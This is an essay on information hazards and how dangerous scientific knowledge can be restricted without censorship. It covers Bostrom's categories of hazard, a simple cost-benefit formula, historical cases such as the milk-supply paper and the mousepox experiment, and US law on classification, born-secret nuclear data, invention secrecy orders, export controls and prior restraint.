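# Restricting dangerous knowledge without censorship: legal measures, voluntary norms and the abuse of official secrecy

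## What an information hazard is and the ways to restrict one

An information hazard is a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). Nuclear physicists, biologists, cryptographers and artificial intelligence researchers have all had to decide what to do with such findings, though sometimes their governments have decided for them.

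An information hazard need only pose a risk of harm. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards* points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. It also warns against applying the label too broadly, for example to the whole of biology, and suggests "potential information hazard" for cases where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm. The harm can also be trivial, as in Bostrom's example of his grandfather, who could never resist hinting at the result of a football match that Bostrom's father was planning to watch later.

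### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the information travels, and three of the forms matter most for policy.

A data hazard is a risk that comes from specific details. Bostrom's examples include the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon and, on a smaller scale, a burglar's knowledge of where a family keeps its money and when they will be back.

An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without details. The idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be enough for a well-prepared physicist to work out the rest. Demonstrating that an idea works also helps others pursue it. After August 1945, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work and that money spent on a bomb programme need not be wasted.

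An attention hazard is the risk that comes from drawing attention to a dangerous idea, even one already in print. Most of the countless ways to do harm work poorly, so an attacker has to search for the effective ones, and public worry can help him find them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes an April 1999 message in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, wrote that the group became aware of such weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them". Biologists worry about press coverage for the same reason. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, complained that news reports about one virology experiment had explained to everyone a possibility that specialists already knew about. He deliberately left out the citations when he mentioned other hazardous material that was already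 public.

Attention hazards are difficult to suppress because trying to hide information can draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a British intelligence officer, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it, though Bostrom describes the book as rather dull. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) see the same danger in late attempts at secrecy in biology, because a public dispute over whether a result should have been published shows malicious readers which results the experts fear.

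### Falsehoods, private data and troop movements

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard excludes false information, which can also do a lot of damage. The usual response to a false claim is to correct it, but a weapon design that works has no error to correct.

Bostrom's catalogue includes embarrassment and loss of privacy, but for policy purposes private data are a separate matter. Privacy rules protect the person the information is about, and that person can often waive them. Marx (2001), in *Censorship and Secrecy, Social and Legal Perspectives*, notes that a doctor or lawyer may reveal a confidence if the client agrees. Nobody can give that kind of consent on behalf of everyone a weapon design might kill.

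Bostrom's definition covers ordinary state secrets, as "enemy hazards", as well as dangerous science. *Security Classification of Information*, a treatise on American practice, gives troop movements, ship sailings and the deployment of forces as typical examples of such secrets. The line between them and dangerous science comes from a distinction that the physicist L. N. Ridenour drew and that *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, a chapter on classification principles, develops. Ridenour told a Senate committee in 1946 that if he was thinking of a number and wouldn't tell you, you would have no way of finding it out, but if he knew how much uranium a bomb needs and wouldn't tell you, you could still measure it yourself.

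An invasion date is short and easy to steal, but the planners can change it at the last moment and need to guard it only until the invasion starts. A fact of nature never changes, and any competent laboratory with the right materials can discover it, so secrecy can only delay others from learning it. Ridenour concluded that governments should leave scientific information unclassified and stay ahead by working faster.

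The distinction also affects who has to keep quiet. A navy can protect a sailing date mostly by controlling its own people. But to keep a fact of nature secret, a government may have to silence strangers who found it without official help, so restricting dangerous science raises free speech questions that protecting sailing dates mostly doesn't.

### One worrying paper

Scientists usually encounter information hazards as a question about their own work. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, describes someone considering a project that will probably create or spread scientific knowledge that others could use for beneficial or harmful ends. The chance of harmful use is high enough that it's unclear whether the project is permissible. Research of this kind is called dual-use research.

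Suppose that a microbiologist working on a vaccine accidentally discovers a way to make it fail and drafts a paper about the discovery. Vaccine makers need to know about it, but someone planning an attack would also want to know.

A voluntary norm is a rule that members of a profession follow without legal compulsion. For example, a researcher's field may expect her to consult a biosecurity reviewer before submitting a paper that contains hazardous information, and she may remove a section as a result. If she ignores the norm, she may annoy her colleagues, but she has broken no law. Social suasion, which is looser still, is the use of appeals, praise, disapproval and reputation to change what people publish. An older colleague might telephone and ask her to hold the paper back, or several might say in public that a responsible journal wouldn't print it, but she remains free to publish it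 in full.

Classification is an official decision that information is secret and that only authorised people may see it. Any public body with the power to decide that knowledge is too dangerous to be public is, for short, a classifying agency. If such an agency had commissioned the vaccine work, it could classify the result, and she could then discuss it only with people who held the right clearance. Classification mostly covers information that a government produces, pays for or controls. (The great exception is the American "born secret" doctrine, under which certain nuclear information counts as classified from the moment anyone creates it.)

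If she did the work privately and will not be talked out of publishing, a government that wants to stop her has to turn to censorship, which means using legal force to stop private people from publishing or to punish them for it. The government can issue an order forbidding publication in advance, called a prior restraint, or prosecute her after the paper is out.

Marx uses the word "censorship" more widely, and counts self-censorship as its most common form in Western societies. The narrower sense is useful because it separates a scientist whom colleagues have persuaded not to publish from one whom a court has forbidden to. The separation isn't perfect, though. Marx observes that penalties after publication also frighten other people into restraint, and an author who cuts a paragraph for fear of prosecution is hardly acting voluntarily.

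### From doing nothing to prosecution

The mildest response to an information hazard is to do nothing, which Bostrom thinks is often best. Ignorance has its own dangers, and the benefits of information may be so large that, even after counting every hazard, society spends too little on finding things out.

The next option is to do less of the research. Bostrom notes that mitigation need not involve bans, censorship or secrecy, since people can put less effort into discovering and spreading certain things. Releasing more information can reduce some hazards, because the danger comes from knowing only part of the story. Policy changes in other areas can address others. If new genetic tests tell customers more about their risks than insurers know, and so threaten to ruin private health insurance, a country can provide publicly funded health care instead of restricting the tests. Laboratory work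 is best reviewed before the experiment, when, as Esvelt argues, other experts could still suggest a safer way to get the same benefit.

A scientist who already has a result can publish it with omissions. For example, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how easily outsiders can influence the sources that AI search tools cite. It includes the measurements on the grounds that manipulators can already buy the know-how and defenders need the numbers, but it omits the templates that would make manipulation easier.

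Leaving out details can also do harm, though. In 2013 researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin, one that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, got a journal's permission to publish without the genetic sequence. Lewis and colleagues think this was well meant but may have increased the risk, since fewer groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they contradicted the claim about antitoxins, so the omission had also kept an error from being corrected sooner. Philip Campbell of *Nature* gave a more practical objection to the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). His journal had decided in 2012 not to redact key findings or send them only to selected readers, partly because nobody could say who would hold the missing data or who would choose the readers.

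Delay and limited access come next, and which is stronger depends on the terms. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, suggested to the same committee that access to dangerous information could be slowed for a time as an alternative to immediate release. Computer security has an established form of this called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed delay. Limited access means showing the material only to vetted people. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) includes both in a four-level scale for AI safety research: full release, release with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release with a public notice that something is being held back. Ranking delay as the strictest level seems right if the delay is open-ended, but not if it lasts ninety days. Navaie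 also worries that, without a fixed procedure, the exception for dangerous material could become a cover for "selective opacity".

The state can put direct pressure on research by attaching conditions to funding. On July 28, 2026, the American government banned federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research (broadly, experiments that make a disease agent more harmful), according to *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal funder of medical research. It also tightened review and reporting for other work. Under the policy's text (U.S. Government, 2026), agencies must change their review processes and grant terms to match. A funding ban is formally weaker than a ban on the research, since a scientist with other money can continue, but it may have much the same effect on a laboratory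 that depends on federal grants.

Classification is a still stronger restriction. In the United States, it is supposed to be the main way to restrict federally funded science. A 1985 presidential directive, which the National Academies treat as the foundation of current policy, bars restrictions on conducting or reporting such research unless the government has classified it or a statute provides for them. Some people now want something similar for AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a scheme in which high-risk organisations and researchers would submit results to an authority before publishing them, and cites American law on nuclear weapons and secret patents as precedents.

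Punishment is at the far end of the range of restrictions. A prosecution can't make readers forget what they have read, so its main use is to deter other authors.

This order is only approximate, because the same measure can be gentle or severe depending on who imposes it. Our microbiologist might wait six months because she thinks it wise, because her funder's contract requires it, or because a judge will jail her otherwise. The paper comes out on the same day in all three cases, but the consequences of refusing differ. Voluntary norms and social suasion therefore have no fixed place in the order, because either can lead her to leave something out, delay publication or not do the experiment at all.

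### Bostrom's two conclusions, and the problem of trust

Bostrom sketches two opposite responses to these hazards. The first is to take the harms seriously. Universities would give up their unconditional devotion to truth and ask which fields to support, which to leave alone and which perhaps to actively impede. Scholars tend to favour their own subjects, so outsiders would help decide, and democratic preferences would have more influence over the direction of research.

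The other response is to remain committed to openness. Its supporters can admit that true information is often harmful. They need only hold that free inquiry has done enormous good, that attempts to curb it are dangerous, and that people are better off on balance without such attempts.

Bostrom doesn't choose between openness and restriction. He remarks that the best argument for uncompromising openness may itself rest on an information hazard, because norms of truthfulness are fragile and each convenient exception weakens them. He also warns that restrictive policies have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on officials whose power depends on the secrets they hold.

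That warning applies much more to some measures than to others. When an author leaves a gap in a paper, readers can see the gap and complain about it or try to fill it. When a committee vets people for access, those it turns away at least know that the information exists. But an official who classifies a finding often has to hide the reasons too, since fully explaining why something is dangerous tends to reveal it. Outsiders then have great difficulty telling a justified secret from overclassification, which means classifying information whose release would not do enough harm to justify secrecy. They also can't easily detect abuse of classification, which means using secrecy for some purpose other than security, such as hiding wrongdoing or avoiding a lawsuit. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* describes a conflict between secrecy and democracy itself, since citizens need to know what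 their government is doing in order to take part in governing.

Relying on mild measures carries a different risk. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns both that the spread of dangerous knowledge may be irreversible and that restricting access concentrates power. Persuasion fails if one determined author ignores it. Legal force can stop that author, at least for a while, but the stronger the measure, the more its safety depends on the honesty and judgement of whoever applies it. Secrecy removes much of the evidence that others would need to check how the measure is being used.

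## When withholding knowledge does more good than publishing it

Withholding a piece of information does more good than publishing it only if four things are true:

1. The information adds to what attackers can do.
2. They would not soon get it some other way.
3. Withholding it really does keep it from them.
4. Defenders lose less by going without it than attackers do.

If any of the first three is false, withholding prevents no harm and the benefits of openness are lost for nothing. The fourth is harder to judge, because those benefits are often ordinary and steady, while the harm is rare and may be enormous. *Protecting Sensitive Information* (Boyd, 2011) gives the example of American gas pipelines. People digging holes occasionally punctured them, with lethal results, so industry and government advertised their locations as widely as possible. After September 11, 2001, reports warned that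 terrorists could attack the pipelines, and gas companies began taking the maps off their websites. Whether that saved lives depends on how many attacks the maps would have made possible and how many accidents they would have prevented.

### Comparing the harm with the benefit

Publication does more harm than good in a given year if

p × H > B

where p is the amount by which publication raises the yearly chance of misuse, H is the number of people the misuse would kill, and B is the number of lives that publication would save in a year.

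Consider the microbiologist who found a way to make a vaccine fail. Suppose (all the numbers here are invented) that publishing her paper would raise the yearly chance of an attack by 0.0002, that an attack would kill 100,000 people, and that vaccine makers who read the paper would save 15 lives a year. Publication would then cause 0.0002 × 100,000 = 20 deaths a year on average and prevent 15, so she should withhold the paper. If the added chance were half as large, publication would cause 10 deaths a year on average, and she should publish. The expected deaths equal the lives saved when the added chance is 0.00015.

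p is only the amount by which publication raises the yearly chance of an attack. If that chance is 0.0010 without her paper and 0.0012 with it, p is still 0.0002.

Nobody could measure a difference that small. Boyd notes that eight years after two snipers killed ten people around Washington in 2002, nobody had copied them, and argues that people shouldn't judge the danger of information by such quiet periods. The arithmetic supports this argument for rare catastrophes. If the paper were the only source of danger, the chance of eight years without an attack would be 99.84% with the higher value of p and 99.92% with the lower one, so she would learn almost nothing from eight quiet years about which value was right.

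Lewis and colleagues think that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. If the microbiologist thinks 0.0001 and 0.001 are equally likely, she should use the average, 0.00055, which gives 55 expected deaths a year. The higher guess accounts for 50 of them. But the benefits are uncertain too. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, ask how anyone would assess the future value of a scientific finding. A small chance that her paper leads to a much better vaccine could raise the average benefit just as sharply.

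The formula won't settle many close cases, but it does at least make people count both the benefits and the harms. The political scientists Shapiro and Siegel complain that people discussing whether to share information tend to consider only how easily terrorists could exploit it. Officials also have a personal reason to focus on that risk. If they release information about a target and terrorists then attack it, the public may blame them even if releasing it was the right decision on average.

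### If someone else will find it anyway

Scientists often defend publication by saying that somebody else would soon find the same thing. Suppose another laboratory will publish the vaccine result in ten years whatever the microbiologist does. With the original numbers, withholding saves five lives a year on balance, or 50 over the ten years. If the other laboratory is only a year behind, withholding saves five lives in total, so the decision matters less but withholding is still the better choice. With the lower value of p, withholding leads to five more deaths a year on balance, so she should publish in either case.

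The length of the delay can change the answer if arranging secrecy does the same amount of harm however long the delay lasts. Suppose it takes experts away from other work, and eight people die as a result. With the original numbers, a ten-year delay still does more good than publishing, but a one-year delay doesn't.

What people do with the delay also matters. At the lower value of p, publication would cause 10 deaths a year and prevent 15. If the microbiologist can tell the vaccine makers privately, and they can prevent 12 of those 15 deaths by fixing the vaccine, keeping the paper from everyone else avoids the 10 deaths and fails to prevent only three. Once the better vaccine is in use, the paper is also less dangerous to publish.

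All this assumes that attackers and defenders would benefit from the rediscovery at the same time, and they might not. Lewis and colleagues note that a few highly sophisticated attackers probably already know an easy discovery or will soon make it, so sharing it mostly helps defenders. Publicising even an easy discovery is risky if there are many unsophisticated attackers, because plenty of them would never have made it. A researcher's rivals may also be withholding the result for the same reasons she is, in which case the most optimistic of them decides for everyone by publishing (the "unilateralist's curse").

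### Information that is already public

In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University that modelled a terrorist attack on the American milk supply. An official at the Department of Health and Human Services called it "a road map for terrorists" and asked the journal not to publish it. The Scientist reported that the journal held the paper for four weeks and then published it as originally accepted. The department still objected but, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*, it could not block unclassified data.

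Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, argued in an editorial quoted by Fox News that anything in the article important to a terrorist was "already immediately available" to anyone with web access. Boyd calls this defence spurious. Thinking of an attack is an important part of planning it, and scattered, mundane facts can become sensitive once someone puts them together.

The American government had already tested what people could do with scattered facts. In the Nth Country experiment of 1964, it recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design a bomb from published literature alone. They produced a design that reviewers considered workable. The result supports Boyd's point about combining public facts, but it also suggests that capable people can do the combining themselves. The published literature gave the physicists a design but not the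 means to build it. Lewis and colleagues observe that even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in banking software.

A good summary can still save an adversary a lot of time. In August 1945 the American government released the Smyth Report, an unclassified history of the Manhattan Project, partly to educate the public about the atomic bomb and partly to signal what people could say about it. The physicist Leo Szilard thought that it "clearly indicates the road" other nations would have to travel, but officials judged that it gave away nothing vital. The historian Michael Gordin, whom Boyd quotes, considers it perhaps the Soviet bomb project's most important single source of American information. Soviet research institutes received 30,000 translated copies. Gordin adds that the Soviets would otherwise have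 had to write their own guidebook, so withholding the report would probably have slowed them down without stopping them. An Iraqi weapons scientist who defected said that Saddam Hussein's nuclear programme was using the same material decades later.

Sometimes the idea for an attack is more useful to an attacker than the technical details. Boyd cites a 1999 message in which al-Zawahiri credited al-Qaeda's enemies with drawing its attention to biological and chemical weapons, in response to people who publish attack scenarios and say that terrorists will think of everything themselves. Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to an associate and had no obvious reason to invent this, so the message is good evidence that attention hazards are real. But he was describing repeated public alarm, which no editor could have prevented by rejecting one paper. The programme he then helped to start had a budget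 of only $2,000 to $4,000.

Carrying out an attack is also much harder than thinking of it. Milton Leitenberg, a security researcher writing in the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, disputed Wein's assumption that terrorists could easily get the toxin they would need. Several scientific papers had reported that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, had produced it. Leitenberg traced these reports to unreliable early police accounts and concluded that the cult had never obtained the right organism. He also recalled that at a 1997 workshop, the director of a Polish biodefence laboratory, who had spent a lifetime working on that organism, asked colleagues how to get consistent results.

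Scientific papers seldom convey this sort of hands-on skill, and many would-be attackers have failed for lack of it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, suggests that AI systems connected to automated laboratories may let untrusted people do without it. The paper also cites evidence from 2023 and 2024 that general-purpose language models add only slightly to the biological risk from internet searches, but that evidence is of little use in judging the far more capable models of 2026. If machines can supply the missing skill, old papers that were nearly useless to amateurs may become dangerous without anyone publishing anything new.

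### When suppression spreads the secret

By the time the health department objected to the milk paper, journalists already had advance copies, and Leitenberg says it was possible to get one within a day or two. During the delay, Wein summarised the paper's conclusions in the *New York Times*, and the story eventually appeared in more than 500 newspapers. The request to hold the paper probably increased its readership.

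Part of the problem, Bostrom explains, is that an adversary who discovers that somebody is trying to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. In 2010 the Pentagon repeated the mistake Thatcher had made with *Spycatcher* when it bought and destroyed 9,500 copies of *Operation Dark Heart*, a former intelligence officer's memoir of Afghanistan. Dozens of advance copies had already gone out. Boyd recounts that readers could compare them with the censored edition to find the sensitive passages, and that the censored edition became a bestseller. In Britain, newspapers reported in 1975 that a patent on the nerve agent VX was available in public libraries, so withdrawing it at that point meant hiding a document the press had just publicized.

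An official reaction can also confirm that a document is accurate. Hugh DeWitt, a retired government physicist, thought that the hydrogen bomb article the government tried to stop in 1979 would have been quickly forgotten if officials had said "no comment". Even renouncing a weapon can draw attention to it. Lewis and colleagues write that the Geneva Protocol's public repudiation of biological weapons inspired the Japanese programme by showing Japan that Western powers thought them useful.

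These cases make suppression look more hopeless than it is, because successful suppression rarely becomes known. Lewis and colleagues mention rumours of researchers who got a surprising and potentially hazardous result, threw out their virus stocks and never published. Nobody can count how often that has happened. In the failed attempts at censorship, the authorities mostly acted in public and after copies were already circulating, whereas a scientist who quietly drops a paper that nobody has seen draws no attention to it.

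### Whether defenders need it more

In 2001 Australian scientists published the results of an experiment meant to produce a contagious contraceptive for mice. Their modified mousepox virus killed the mice instead, including many that had been immunised. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which raised the worry that somebody could use a similar change to defeat the smallpox vaccine. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, the two committees that reviewed the experiment had raised no issues beyond routine containment.

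A National Academy of Sciences panel, quoted by Boyd, later defended publication because the paper contained little technical information that wasn't already abundantly available and because it alerted scientists to a danger. These reasons are in tension, since the paper couldn't have alerted scientists to a danger they already knew about, and if it alerted defenders, it may have alerted attackers as well. Both reasons can hold only if the techniques were public but few people had noticed what they could do, in which case the paper mainly drew attention to the danger.

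Publicity may still have helped defenders more than attackers. Some experts thought the paper helped biosecurity by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough, which prompted work on drugs against smallpox. The Australian government argued that without the paper, another group might create a more dangerous virus by accident. But researchers from the same institution said that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. Ian Ramshaw, one of the scientists who did it, came to regret starting the project because he thought a virus that sterilised people would be as bad as one that killed them.

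Lewis and colleagues want a higher bar for disclosing information about vaccine-resistant smallpox than in the botulinum toxin case, because such a virus could threaten civilisation. In the formula, H is so large that even a tiny added chance of misuse could outweigh a good deal of progress on drugs. But secrecy can increase a natural danger while reducing a deliberate one. In the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers, withholding the results would also hinder people watching for dangerous natural strains, so Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature among the "bad actors".

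Shapiro and Siegel approach the same question with a model in which a government looks for weaknesses to fix while terrorists look for weaknesses to attack. Releasing general information speeds up both searches. Terrorists who keep searching may find a better target, but they also give the government more time to fix it. If the government searches much faster, waiting isn't worthwhile for the terrorists, so they attack early and usually hit something less valuable. If the terrorists search much faster, any release does harm. Between these extremes, the better the government is at using the information relative to the terrorists, the more it gains from releasing it.

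One view is that the government usually has the advantage over terrorist groups, because it can draw on universities and independent analysts while most of these groups have few people to spare for research. That seems right for a gap in airport security, which officials may be able to close soon after they learn of it. It is less convincing for a pathogen, since a new drug or vaccine can take years to develop.

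Publicity sometimes gets a weakness fixed, but it can also expose the weakness for years before anyone acts. Power companies became serious about stockpiling spare parts for the electricity grid only after many articles had described the shortage. Boyd's counterexample is a public report from 2003, in which Congress's auditors described weaknesses in the licensing of radioactive materials. Four years later, investigators found that the regulator still hadn't dealt with them. Anyone planning an attack could have used the report in the meantime. The second investigation forced the regulator to suspend the licensing programme.

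The milk paper is harder to score. Wein told reporters that publishing it "would make the food supply safer, not less safe", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Shapiro and Siegel take his side, arguing that the health department's objection made sense only if it knew that the dairy industry had not fixed the problem. Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association said that the industry had been working on the threat since 2002 and that changes in processing had substantially eliminated it. If he was right, defenders hardly needed the paper, but terrorists couldn't have done much with it either. (He also worried about frightening people away from milk, which is a reason for discretion that has more to do with sales than with terrorism.)

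Detlefsen also complained that Wein had relied on research into other foods, when studies of milk itself were more reassuring. He conceded that the milk studies weren't public. Secrecy had therefore helped cause the error he complained about, and publication gave critics a chance to correct it. In an editorial quoted in Reason's *Bioterrorism*, Alberts mentioned scientists who already planned to challenge some of the paper's conclusions.

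One compromise is to tell only the defenders. Shapiro and Siegel think this can work when officials know of a specific weakness and can tell the site's owner directly, although an owner who faces no public pressure may not spend enough on fixing it. It works badly when nobody knows who could use the information. Wein and another colleague, Manas Baveja, used performance figures from a federal agency's website to find a weakness in the fingerprint checks at American borders. They also worked out a better procedure, and the government began to adopt a version of it. The programme's managers had never considered that anyone might cheat the system in that way, so they had never thought to send the figures to an outside expert.

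## What the law lets a state keep secret or forbid

The milk paper used no government secrets, so the health officials who objected to it could only ask the journal not to print it. American law gives the government wide control over its own information but much less over what private people discover. The main exceptions cover nuclear data, patent applications and exports, and few court rulings show how far they reach.

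### How classification works

Presidents have written most of the classification rules by executive order. The current rules come from President Obama's Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), which no president appears to have replaced as of December 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, treated it as the governing order in August 2025 in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). In September 2026 an appeals panel that works under the order was reviewing records of the 9/11 Commission, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's post *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026).

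Suppose a defence agency paid for the microbiologist's vaccine work and now wants to classify her result. Only an "original classification authority" can make that decision. This is the president, the vice president, an agency head or other official designated by the president, or someone who has been delegated the power in writing. In fiscal 2024, 19 agencies reported 1,661 such delegations. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence sources or scientific matters relating to national security. The official must judge that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security", and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

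The expected damage also sets the level of classification. "Damage" makes a document Confidential, "serious damage" Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" Top Secret. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify something should leave it unclassified, and one with significant doubt about the level should choose the lower.

This test covers the harm from disclosure but not the benefit. The official doesn't have to consider how many lives vaccine makers would save if they could read the paper. Officials consider the public interest later, when they decide whether to declassify, but the order never defines it, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes. The order bans the classification of basic research "not clearly related to the national security", but research on how to defeat a vaccine probably wouldn't qualify.

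The official also has to set an expiry date. If no earlier date makes sense, the limit is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. Information that would reveal a human source or the key design concepts of a weapon of mass destruction can stay secret for longer. Leaked information remains classified even after newspapers have published it.

Most people who mark documents as classified make none of these judgements. Anyone who copies or summarises classified material must carry its markings forward, and others follow written guides that list what to classify. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, officials made 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, which rely on existing markings or guides, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. A mistake in a guide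 can therefore be repeated in many documents. The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine guides in fiscal 2024 and found faults in eight.

The order binds people through their connection with the government. A person may see classified information only with official approval, a need to know it and a signed nondisclosure agreement. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal and apply to officials, contractors, licensees and grantees. Courts also enforce the agreements. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the required review, even though the government didn't claim in the case that the book contained classified information.

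A microbiologist who works with private money has signed no secrecy agreement, and the order does not let officials classify her paper. If she has a federal grant and believes that her result needs classification, she must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. Other secrecy laws can still apply to privately funded researchers. The Espionage Act of 1917, for example, can apply to people outside government who disclose defence secrets, but prosecutors have mostly used it against people who leaked the government's own information.

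The order gives outsiders no right they can enforce in court, even if an official breaks its rule against classifying information to hide lawbreaking. In other lawsuits, the government can withhold secret evidence under *United States v. Reynolds* (1953).

### Born secret

Different rules apply to nuclear information, and an executive order can't override them. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and replaced in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers nearly all information about designing, making and using nuclear weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, and using that material to generate power, except what the government has declassified. Quist (2002) explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that Restricted Data is secret from the moment it is created, without any official decision, even if the government neither owns nor controls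 it.

The Act doesn't stop a physicist working alone from creating Restricted Data, but it prohibits her from passing it to anyone without authorisation. Since she has no clearance, it might also prohibit her from keeping it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that criminal penalties require intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. The attorney general can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance.

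Congress had considered an early draft of the 1946 Act that would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. One witness told senators that in his experience the two ran into each other "in indescribable confusion", and the final version controlled both.

When private work did fall under the Act, officials usually got what they wanted by asking. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their research on enriching uranium with centrifuges, and they did. Under regulations from 1998, privately generated information can be classified as Restricted Data only if the secretary or deputy secretary of energy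 personally makes that decision in writing. The secretary first did this in June 2001, for information about a laser process. Classification of private work is therefore less automatic than "born secret" suggests.

### Patents and exports

The government can also bar a private inventor who applies for a patent from disclosing the invention. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order if the head of an interested agency thinks disclosure would harm national security, according to the office's notice in the Federal Register (2025). The office then withholds the patent. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who violates it risks up to two years in prison and the loss of the patent, though one who obeys can claim compensation.

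New secrecy orders on inventions rose from 45 in fiscal 2020 to 356 in fiscal 2024, when 6,471 orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* reports that the government imposed 102 orders and rescinded 30 in fiscal 2025, leaving 6,543 in force. Most orders cover inventions that the government helped to develop. Only 18 of the orders in fiscal 2025 went to inventors without government ties, according to *Your patent sucks*, a video for inventors.

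In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received such an order for a cipher device, and the government withdrew it within months after his university protested. The Act has a large gap because it applies only to people who seek patents. The microbiologist could avoid it by publishing her paper without applying for one.

Export controls apply to information as well as goods. The State Department licenses exports of technical data about military items, and the Commerce Department does the same for technology that also has civilian uses. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign student in an American laboratory can count as an export. In 2009 a judge sentenced John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, to four years in prison, partly for giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to data from an Air Force drone project.

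Both sets of rules largely exempt published information and fundamental research, roughly research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Without those exemptions, much ordinary science would require a licence. But officials have sometimes treated publication as an export. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take its files for 3D-printed guns off the internet. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to lift the restriction while the group's lawsuit continued, but did not decide whether it violated the group's right to free speech. The government settled in 2018. In June 2026 the government issued an export-control order on AI models.

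### The heavy burden on prior restraint

The First Amendment limits all these powers when the government tries to stop a publication in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had closed a Minneapolis newspaper for publishing "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" attacks on local officials. The justices held, five to four, that the officials could sue for libel afterwards but the state couldn't silence the paper beforehand. But Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes allowed some exceptions. He wrote that nobody would question that a government at war could prevent publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". Those are short-lived secrets about the government's own plans, and none of his examples was a scientific fact.

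In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam that the analyst Daniel Ellsberg had leaked. The government got court orders that temporarily stopped the *Times*, and then the *Washington Post*, from publishing more. Within about two weeks of the first order, the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. The Court held, in an unsigned opinion, that any prior restraint carries "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity", and that the government had not met its burden of justifying one.

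The ruling established that classifying a document isn't enough to stop a newspaper from publishing it, but the justices didn't agree on what would be. All nine wrote separate opinions. Justice Potter Stewart required certainty that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people, and lawyers often treat his phrase as the test. Justice Byron White, who joined Stewart's opinion, stressed that Congress hadn't authorised injunctions of this kind. He also suggested that the government might be able to prosecute the newspapers after publication.

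### The hydrogen bomb article

In March 1979 the government brought a case with the congressional authority it had lacked in 1971. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. He wrote "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. He and his editors wanted to show that nuclear secrecy did more to prevent public debate than to protect anyone. The magazine sent a draft to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. The department replied that the draft contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

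Its lawyers accepted that the nuclear science in the article was public. Zhang and Henderson quote their argument that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Boyd's point about scattered facts becoming sensitive in combination had become a legal argument. (The executive order now applies similar reasoning to the government's own records, since officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new.)

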